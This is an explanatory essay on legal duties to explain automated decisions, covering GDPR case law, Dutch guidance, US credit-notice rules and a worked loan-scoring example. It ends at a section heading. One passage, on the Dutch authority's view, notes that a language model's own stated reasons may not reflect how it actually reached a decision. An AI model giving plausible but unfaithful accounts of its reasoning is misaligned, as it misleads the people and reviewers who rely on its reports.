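# Explanation requirements for automated decisions and what limited review of short justifications can verify

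## What a short justification is and what a reviewer can ask of it

An explanation requirement is a legal rule that obliges whoever makes a decision to give reasons for it. Such rules apply to lenders, public authorities, judges and, in many cases, arbitrators (private judges whom the parties to a dispute appoint). The reasons are often brief. The courts, regulators, auditors, appeal bodies and internal supervisors who review them seldom decide the matter again. Most look for certain kinds of fault, using whatever documents they can get. Software complicates this arrangement because a computer system may have made the decision, written the reasons, or both.

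### One refused loan

Suppose a lender scores every applicant on three factors. Payment history earns up to 100 points, level of debt up to 80 (the less debt, the more points) and the age of the applicant's accounts up to 60. The pass mark is 160. One applicant gets 60 for payment history, 30 for debt and 50 for account age. The total is 140, so the lender refuses the loan. The only reason given in the refusal letter is "level of debt".

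That phrase is a justification, meaning the reasons a decision-maker states for one decision, whether or not they produced it. An explanation is an account of how the decision-maker actually reached the decision. For this loan, it would consist of the three scores, their sum and the comparison with 160. Stated reasons are faithful when they match what produced the decision. "Level of debt" is faithful but incomplete. Debt accounts for 50 of the 100 points the applicant missed, and 20 more points on debt would have secured the loan. But 20 more points on payment history would also have secured it, and the applicant never learns that. Account age could have added only 10 points, so it could not have changed the result by itself.

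Scholars do not all use "explanation" and "justification" in the same way. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, separates an explanation, which describes how a decision arose, from a justification, which gives the reasons that make it acceptable. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, links this distinction to one that philosophers of science draw between how a researcher arrives at an idea and how the researcher later defends it.

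Whether a justification is sound also doesn't determine whether the outcome is correct. Suppose the lender's file overstated the applicant's debt, and the true figure would have earned 40 points instead of 30. The corrected total would be 150, and the lender's own rule would still require refusal, although the reason given rested on a wrong fact. It is also possible that every number was accurate and the lender followed its rule correctly, but the applicant would have repaid every instalment.

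### Five questions

A reviewer can put five questions to any justification, from a one-line letter to a long judgment:

1. Does the justification say enough to meet the rule that requires it?
2. Do the facts and authorities it cites exist, and do they match the record?
3. Do the stated reasons lead to the outcome?
4. Are the stated reasons what produced the outcome?
5. Would the decision-maker decide like cases alike?

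A reviewer can mostly judge whether a justification says enough by comparing the letter with the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and "level of debt" is more specific than "you did not meet our standards". But if a rule required lenders to list every factor that could have changed the result, a reviewer would need the score sheet to notice that the letter left out payment history.

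To check facts, a reviewer needs the record, meaning the documents, data and logs that the decision-maker had and that the reviewer may see. For the loan, the reviewer needs the credit file and has to check whether the debts in it belong to this applicant. Anyone with a law library can check whether a case that a judge cites exists, but a reviewer needs the transcript to check whether a witness said what the judge reports.

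Whether the reasons lead to the outcome is a question of logic, which a reviewer can settle from the text alone if the author has written out every step. *Record Sufficiency* uses a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a claim rests on data, and a general rule, called the warrant, allows a reasoner to get from the data to the claim. The scheme also covers support for the warrant, how firmly the claim holds, and the circumstances that would defeat it. In the lender's refusal letter, the claim is the refusal and the data is the debt. The letter omits both the warrant, that fewer than 160 points means no loan, and the applicant's points, so a reader can confirm only that debt is the sort of thing that counts against a borrower.

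A reviewer cannot tell from reading a justification whether the stated reasons produced the outcome. If the lender's software had turned the applicant down because of a postcode, and a second program had then picked "level of debt" because it sounds respectable, the letter would read the same as if debt had been the real reason. To check, the reviewer needs the system itself, or at least black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the model. They can then change the debt score from 30 to 50 and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose testing for discrimination in the same way, by resubmitting a loan application with only the applicant's race changed. Such tests have weaknesses, but they do not require the lender to disclose its model.

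To judge consistency, a reviewer needs other cases to compare or a system on which to test invented ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a bank, which may properly treat income as decisive but is doing something wrong if it relies on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases. They list three questions an explanation should answer: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently or two different ones came out the same. A reviewer who has only the refusal letter can take the lender's word on the first question but cannot begin to answer the other two.

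Most reviewers conduct some form of limited review, in which they are restricted to listed grounds or partial access and cannot decide the case afresh. When a US court reviews a government agency's decision, for example, Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that it usually assumes the decision is correct unless there is evidence against it, and the agency only has to show that it did not act arbitrarily or at random. A loan refusal at 140 points against a pass mark of 160 would easily pass that test. Nobody would ask whether 160 is a sensible pass mark, whether debt deserves a third of the available points, or whether this borrower would have repaid. The result of a limited review is therefore weak evidence of whether the outcome was right or wrong. Even a lender that fails review because it relied on a mistaken debt figure may only have to redo its reasoning, and may then refuse the same loan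 at 150 points.

### Why reasons are compulsory and why they stay short

The most practical purpose of reasons is to let people contest a decision. The applicant who reads "level of debt" at least knows which entry in the credit file to check. *Record Sufficiency* points out that nobody can challenge a rule, an input or an authority that no one recorded, but adds that a good record creates neither a right to challenge nor a procedure for doing so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Edwards and Veale (2017) for the point that a list of the inputs that mattered can be accurate and still fail as an explanation, if it gives people no help in disputing the decision or getting an error fixed. Some writers would require reasons even where no appeal is possible. Kochan (2026) cites the legal scholar Mashaw for the view that exercising authority without giving reasons treats the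 person under it as a mere object.

Having to give reasons is also supposed to discipline the person who gives them. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) explain that writing reasons should encourage judges to think more deliberately, and publishing them should make judges answerable. Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*, offers some evidence from outside the courtroom. US federal contracting officials had to give reasons for awarding certain contracts without competition, but only when the contract's value exceeded a statutory threshold. Comparing how awards changed on either side of the threshold, Stiglitz found that the duty substantially raised the probability that officials would put a contract out to competition, as the statute intended. Sophisticated parties also arranged for contracts to fall on the convenient side of the threshold, so they evidently took the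 duty seriously. But officials could avoid writing reasons by holding a competition, so the result does not show whether the reasons that others wrote were true.

The remaining purpose is to guide later cases. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the classic statement of this purpose in the article "Giving Reasons" (1995) and again in the book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. Schauer starts from the fact that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe statins to other patients too. Giving a reason is therefore like making a promise, because others rely on it and the decision-maker is presumptively committed to following it next time, unless other reasons outweigh it. In the loan example, an applicant with the same 30 points for debt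 and a perfect 100 for payment history scores 180 and gets the loan. "Level of debt" is a real reason, but nobody could apply it as a rule without the rest of the table.

Despite these benefits, the law does not demand reasons everywhere or at length. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people tend to demand an explanation when the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when discovering an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. Otherwise, the time and effort of explaining usually outweigh the benefits. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why hospitals ask this of new graduates and not of experienced staff. The US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions for review in its 2006 term, according to *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It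 answered most of the other petitions with one sentence. Explaining software decisions also takes engineering work, and may reduce accuracy if a lender gives up a better model for one that it can explain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that trade would be absurd for a toaster but worth making for loans, where society gains the ability to verify that the lender does not discriminate.

Readability is another reason to keep justifications short. Górski argues that formulas and numerical weights are useless to consumers, and reports that even lawyers struggled with the output of technical explanation tools, which highlighted passages of text instead of giving the facts and arguments the lawyers expected. Commercial secrecy also limits what a justification can disclose. According to Górski, the courts in the American litigation over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether an offender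 will commit further crimes, accepted that the maker could keep its method secret as long as the sentence had a separate rationale.

Decision-makers may also withhold reasons to protect finality. Juries give none, partly because opening their verdicts to challenge would slow the system and weaken confidence in trials. Reasons commit the person who gives them, so a court that is unsure about future cases may deliberately keep its reasons narrow. Schauer treats this as prudence rather than laziness, and a terse justification that looks like concealment may have the same explanation.

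### Learned systems and human reasons

The lender in the example uses a written rule. Someone chose the three factors, the points and the pass mark, and anyone with the table can redo the sum. Developers of a learned system instead start with the files of past borrowers, including who repaid, and a formula with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure then adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs fit the past cases, without anyone deciding that debt, for example, is worth 80 points.

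Górski distinguishes interpretable models from "black boxes". In an interpretable model, such as logistic regression, a trained person can follow the formula that turns income or debts into a score. A black box, such as a large neural network, passes the data through many layers of nonlinear steps. The effect of debt may then depend on everything else in the file, so a reviewer cannot be given a fixed table of points for each factor.

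A decision can still depend on a sensitive fact that was left out of the inputs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that shopping data can reveal age, gender and socio-economic status, so a lender could truthfully state that it never asked for an applicant's gender while its model used a close substitute. They also note that a doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis months later, when the patient sues, while a computer system can support an explanation after the fact only if its designers arranged in advance to store what a reviewer would need to rerun the decision. But they wrote that a system that stores its steps exactly avoids the biases that make human accounts unreliable. That was a fair claim in 2017 about software that outputs a score, but it does not apply to a language model that writes its own reasons in prose, because those reasons may not reflect how it reached the decision.

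Górski holds that consumers need a justification (the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them) more than a technical account of the model. Judges, similarly, are not asked for a record of their brain activity. The argument is persuasive about what to put in the letter, but less so about what a reviewer should accept. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an account seems to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case. Reasons given by officials raise a related worry. According to a post on *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, earlier experiments by Stiglitz found that giving reasons improves the public's opinion of a decision, especially when the decision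 looks dubious.

People can misstate the reasons for their choices without intending to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on confabulation, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but the reasons they gave didn't mention position. People sometimes report their reasons more accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants reported how much weight they had given to each feature of the options. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. However, these were controlled tasks with the features laid out in advance, so they resemble filling in a scorecard more than deciding a lawsuit.

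The evidence on judges is thinner and mixed. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, varying a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect. The rates at which judges upheld the decision below differed by 45% between the two defendants, but the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. The study had only 32 judges, and when Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case, they found no sign that legally irrelevant sympathies affected the result and at best weak evidence that the law did. Whatever the true size of the effect, a reader of any one of the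 2016 opinions could not have detected it. The researchers could because they had changed the defendant and compared groups of judges, which an appeal court reviewing a single judgment cannot do.

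## What data-protection and AI laws require an explanation to contain

In the European Union, the refused borrower could ask for more than the phrase "level of debt". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, but for years it was unclear how much more it required a company to provide. The relevant duties are spread over two articles and a preamble, and only the preamble uses the word "explanation".

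Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, the organisation must supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 22(1) adds a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. This includes decisions based on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's finances, health, behaviour or other personal traits.

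Article 22(2) allows such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as health data. These rules apply only when no human really took part in the decision, and companies and regulators disagree about how much human involvement is enough to make them inapplicable.

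Before the GDPR applied, some legal scholars argued that it created only a right to be informed about a system in general terms. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right to obtain an explanation of a decision, but recitals only help courts interpret the articles.

Explanations are also difficult to obtain when two companies share a decision, as they often do. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank refuses the loan, the agency can argue that it decided nothing, and the bank cannot explain a score it did not calculate. The EU's highest court addressed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the score is itself the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, in which case the agency owes the explanation. A lender that treats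 the score as one input among several could still argue that it did not draw strongly on the score.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had a trade secret to protect and had already told her enough.

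In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the court found that she could not work out from this how the agency had reached her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to because it considered the agency's information sufficient, even though the agency had added nothing since the ruling. CK went back to court, and more than five years after the 2019 ruling, judges were still deciding what she was entitled to know.

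There were also signs that the agency's information was wrong. The score it disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, yet she had been refused on the basis of an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. Even a clear account of the equal weighting would apparently have described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

The Vienna court hearing the case asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed the personal data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. For the refused borrower, this would mean the whole points table, including which amounts of debt earn 30 points. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could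 have used the first four items to redo the sum, and the list to check whether the agency scored other people the same way.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result. This largely settles the scholars' dispute in favour of a right to explanation. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, but it did require the explanation to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard on its own. The Court reasoned that the right exists to let people contest a refusal, which they can't do without understanding why they were refused. An organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing.

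The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the refused borrower, such a counterfactual explanation could be "with 50 points for debt instead of 30, you would have got the loan". That is short and true, and it gives the borrower something to work on, but it doesn't reveal the pass mark and, like the original letter, it leaves out payment history.

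### Checking that the explanation is true

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough detail to check that the information is accurate. It feared that companies could otherwise provide false information. Advocate General Richard de la Tour agreed that she must, in his advice to the Court of Justice of the European Union before the judgment. He wrote that the person should be able to confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He did not think this required disclosing the algorithm, which most people would not understand.

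The judges did not repeat that test. They held that people can check their personal data under the general right of access in Article 15, so CK could obtain the profile that Dun & Bradstreet had actually sent to the phone operator. They also held that the company must explain how it had produced that profile and why the profile differed from the favourable result it had shown her.

A company that describes a calculation it did not use therefore breaks the law, but the judgment does not guarantee that the person will be able to find out. CK noticed a problem because a good score did not fit with a refusal. If the agency had shown her a poor score and made the same claim of equal weighting, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

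Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work. Its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

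The Vienna court had suggested that the authority or court could also use the secret material to verify the company's account. The Court of Justice required the company to hand over the material only so that the authority or court could decide on disclosure. An authority that has both the model and the explanation could compare them, but the ruling does not require it to.

### The Dutch draft guidance

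The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published draft guidance on 21 April 2026 intended to turn these principles into instructions. The draft is not binding. The consultation closed on 26 May, and the AP then began processing the responses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority's inquiry into right to explanation in automated decision making* (2026). In *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop held that May, the AP promised publication later in the year.

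Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. Organisations would always have to provide a general one, usually before any decision, covering the categories of data they may use and the overall weight of each factor. On request, they would also have to explain the individual decision, including the data used, the weight of each factor in that decision, intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data relate to the outcome. The refused borrower would therefore learn about all three factors. But only people who know their rights will make a request. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention.

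The authority places models on a scale from transparent to opaque. Short sets of rules, small regression models and small decision trees are at the transparent end. The AP gives the example of a formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, so an 80-square-metre house is priced at €500,000. A model like this is easy to explain because changes in the input produce proportionate changes in the output, always in the same direction, and few factors interact.

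Larger rule sets, regressions, trees and some neural networks fall in the middle. Organisations can make these partly transparent with counterfactuals or with feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its estimated contribution to one output. The AP is cautious about both techniques. According to PPC Land, the AP cites a study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it. The AP sees no sufficient technique for models at the opaque end, so before using such a model, an organisation would have to establish whether it could meet its duty to explain.

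The AP also rejects asking a language model to explain its own decision, arguing that the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. Its example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. The multiplication is a good justification, since anyone can confirm that it supports the answer, but it does not describe how the model arrived at 3. Someone who is owed an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" has not received one if they get only an argument that the result is correct. Experiments have since tested how far models' stated reasons can depart from what drives their answers, but this legal point does not depend on them.

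Following an Amsterdam court ruling, the AP tells organisations to avoid the words "may", "could" and "possibly". It objects to a refusal that cites a high score on "FEAT_1_V.0.1" and prefers one that gives the requested loan amount as the most significant factor. The second explanation is much clearer, but on its own it is no easier to verify than "level of debt".

### How strict the duty should be

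There is a good case that the Dutch draft asks for too much. A company can produce a counterfactual for an opaque model by changing the inputs and running the model again. The Court of Justice was willing to let the Vienna court accept this kind of counterfactual for a credit score, so it is hard to see why every opaque model should fail the requirement. The Court also quoted earlier European guidance that companies do not necessarily have to give a complex explanation of their algorithms or disclose them in full. A list of weights and intermediate steps might satisfy the Dutch authority but still confuse the applicant.

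Besides the possible loss of accuracy, there is a risk that applicants who know the exact weights will game the system. The AP accepts that a concrete and demonstrable risk of gaming, or a genuine trade secret, can justify a shorter explanation. It would still require the organisation to explain as much as possible, and to tell the person that it has left something out and why.

The main argument for a stricter duty is that a company can usually choose among several true counterfactuals. The AP's draft mentions a Finnish man who was automatically refused a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Suppose a higher income would also have changed the result. A lender that mentioned only income would have told him the truth, and he would never have suspected discrimination. The Court's suggestion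 is best read as making a counterfactual one acceptable form of explanation in a suitable case, without letting the company pick whichever one is least embarrassing.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed the law that adapted French data protection rules to the GDPR (decision 2018-765 DC). It held that public authorities may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Officials must understand the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The ban on self-revision has little to do with how readable a model is. It could cover an easily read points table that adjusted its own weights every night, but it would not cover a neural network that nobody changes after training, even though officials might be unable to explain that network.

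### The Uber fine

The Dutch authority issued its largest penalty over automated decisions in August 2026. It fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without adequately informing the drivers, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (DutchNews, 2026) gives much the same grounds.

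CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, instead emphasizes that Uber suspended accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them over low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". CNIL had received a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers and worked with the Dutch authority throughout the investigation. The notice mentions a failure to inform drivers only in connection with an earlier €10 million fine, from December 2023. CNIL does not claim to list every finding, and Sterling's report draws on the decision itself, so inadequate information may well have been among the grounds. But most of what is public concerns whether Uber could let software make these decisions at all, and it gives other companies little guidance on what a sufficient explanation would contain.

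Uber said it would appeal, calling the fine disproportionate and pointing out that its policies include human review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that courts do not always uphold large privacy fines. In 2026 a Rome tribunal annulled a €15 million penalty against OpenAI, and a Luxembourg court sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator.

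### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring and recruitment. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision, and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

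It is less certain when people can rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian Social Ministry, gave the starting date as 2 August 2026. But an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect in July 2026 and, according to the *National Law Review*, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, an organisation that receives a request before those dates may well argue that this right is postponed too.

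The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. The Dutch government warned in November 2025 that some of the proposed amendments went beyond simplification and threatened core data protection principles. PPC Land described the negotiations as still contested in April 2026.

### California and Colorado

Two American states are due to apply their own rules from 1 January 2027. California's privacy regulator adopted regulations in 2025 that cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. On request, a business must tell the consumer why it used the technology, what the outcome was and how it used the technology's output. It must also describe the logic well enough for the consumer to understand how the technology processed their information to produce that output. This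 is close to the European standard, except that the business does not have to disclose trade secrets.

Colorado's law covers more decisions but requires less explanation. The state repealed its earlier law on high-risk AI in May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The replacement may take effect later than planned because the company x.AI is challenging it in court. Its duties, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), apply when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision.

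Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. It must also tell consumers how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The bill doesn't expressly require the company to say which factors counted against the consumer. The refused borrower might learn that the lender used version 4 of a scoring product and took data from a credit bureau, without learning that debt mattered. Lenders can use the notice of reasons they must already give under federal credit law if it meets Colorado's requirements. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the state's attorney general must clarify the required content by the date the law takes effect, so the final rules may require more.

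Consumers in Colorado can ask for human review where this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, consider the available primary evidence and not simply defer to the system. A company's employee may therefore see reasons that the consumer never gets. The company may also withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the consumer that it has withheld something. Unlike EU law, the bill does not require the company to submit the secret to a court or regulator.

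### Which questions each law lets a reviewer ask

| Question | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the justification say enough? | Yes | Yes, about the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, about purpose, logic and outcome | Yes, but the notice need not give the factors |
| Are the facts right? | Yes, through access to personal data | Not through this article | Yes, through separate rights to see and correct data | Yes, but there is no right to correct a score |
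| Do the reasons lead to the outcome? | Partly; a short explanation may not allow the person to redo the calculation | Partly | Partly | Rarely, since the notice may contain no reasons |
| Did the reasons produce the outcome? | An authority can investigate; the person usually cannot tell | The article provides no means of checking | The consumer usually cannot tell | The company's human reviewer sees the principal factors |
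| Are like cases decided alike? | An authority can obtain other people's scores | Not through this article | Not through the explanation | Not through the notice; discrimination claims remain possible under other laws |

Reviewers also need time and staff to use these powers. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation can be fixed, the company usually gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general acts. Companies must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years, which should give investigators evidence to examine. For the fiscal year in which the law takes effect, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work would require two-fifths of one full-time post.

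## How a credit score is turned into a short list of reasons

Colorado lets lenders reuse a federal notice that must name the factors that counted against the applicant, which the state's own notice does not have to do. The federal requirement began with 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US law against discrimination in lending. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, find two purposes behind it. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. It also wanted rejected applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that they could improve their position or correct an error.

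### What the notice must contain

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. In the loan example, a letter giving "140 points, pass mark 160" as the reason would break the rule even though it was accurate.

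The CFPB does not specify how many reasons a lender should give, but it advises in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Notices typically contain up to four. Most lenders express them as reason codes, standard phrases that each name one factor, such as "length of employment". Regulation B includes a sample list of these phrases, and lenders may write their own.

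The commentary requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. If an application passes the scoring stage but an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. If the score was too borderline to decide the application and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. "Length of residence" and "level of debt" are enough, without "too short" or "too high". The lender can therefore leave out almost everything that would help a reader check whether the reasons are true.

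Even a familiar phrase can be inaccurate. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with good credit and sufficient income because it could not determine whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The column said it could not, because the income was sufficient, and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead. A reviewer would have to see the underwriting file to catch such a mistake.

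Applicants may receive a second list. When a lender uses a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA because they explain the bureau's score, not the lender's decision.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

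The CFPB published two circulars about these duties that lawyers and researchers still cite. Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that use complex algorithms, including machine learning, in any part of their credit decisions, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The Bureau held that these lenders, like all others, had to give accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 covered how to use the sample forms properly.

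Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the Bureau's statement that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The Bureau said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

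The withdrawn circulars only interpreted a duty that comes from the statute and Regulation B, and Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official commentary stayed the same. A lender that uses a neural network must still give specific and accurate reasons, but the regulator no longer has a current, explicit statement that a model's complexity does not excuse the lender from doing so. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises borrowers' lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

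In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effect on a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The amendment did not change the notice requirements. But a neutral criterion is now unlawful under the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour people for a protected characteristic. Whether the reason stated in the notice was the real one therefore matters more to a discrimination claim than it did before.

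Two non-profits and two companies have sued to overturn the rule, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. They argue that the words "on the basis of" in the statute cover discriminatory effects as well as intent. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported in August that the case was going ahead on a long schedule.

### Two comparison groups, two lists

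To pick the principal reasons, a lender has to decide what to compare the applicant with. The CFPB's commentary describes two methods. In the first, the lender calculates the average points on each factor for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, then finds the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second method uses the averages for all applicants instead.

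For the borrower in the loan example, suppose the two groups have these averages:

| Factor | Borrower | Just passed | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 80 | 20 | 65 | 5 |
| Level of debt | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Account age | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| Total | 140 | 165 | 25 | 155 | 15 |

Payment history is the top reason when the borrower is compared with applicants who just passed, but debt is the top reason when the comparison is with all applicants. People who barely qualify with this lender tend to owe a lot but pay on time, so the borrower's debts look ordinary among them and the payment record stands out. Applicants in general owe less and pay less reliably than that group, which makes the borrower's debt stand out instead.

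Both lists are accurate, and the CFPB accepts both methods. If the lender names two reasons, the two notices give the same reasons in a different order. If it names only one, as this lender did, the method determines which reason the borrower sees. A borrower who sees "payment history" might look for a payment that the credit bureau wrongly recorded as late, while one who sees "level of debt" might pay off a card.

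The commentary also permits any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. The two methods can produce different leading reasons, so a third method can match one but not the other. In the commentary, the CFPB does not tell lenders to state in the notice which comparison group they used, or how large a shortfall must be for a reason to count as principal.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the notice should compare a refused applicant with a profile close to the approval line. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how far they are from qualifying rather than how far they are from an excellent profile. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed for writing these notices. The procedure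 allows such a comparison, but the researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) cites a separate study of the same choice, which covers comparable passing applicants and the effect of the reference distribution.

### Dividing a refusal among factors

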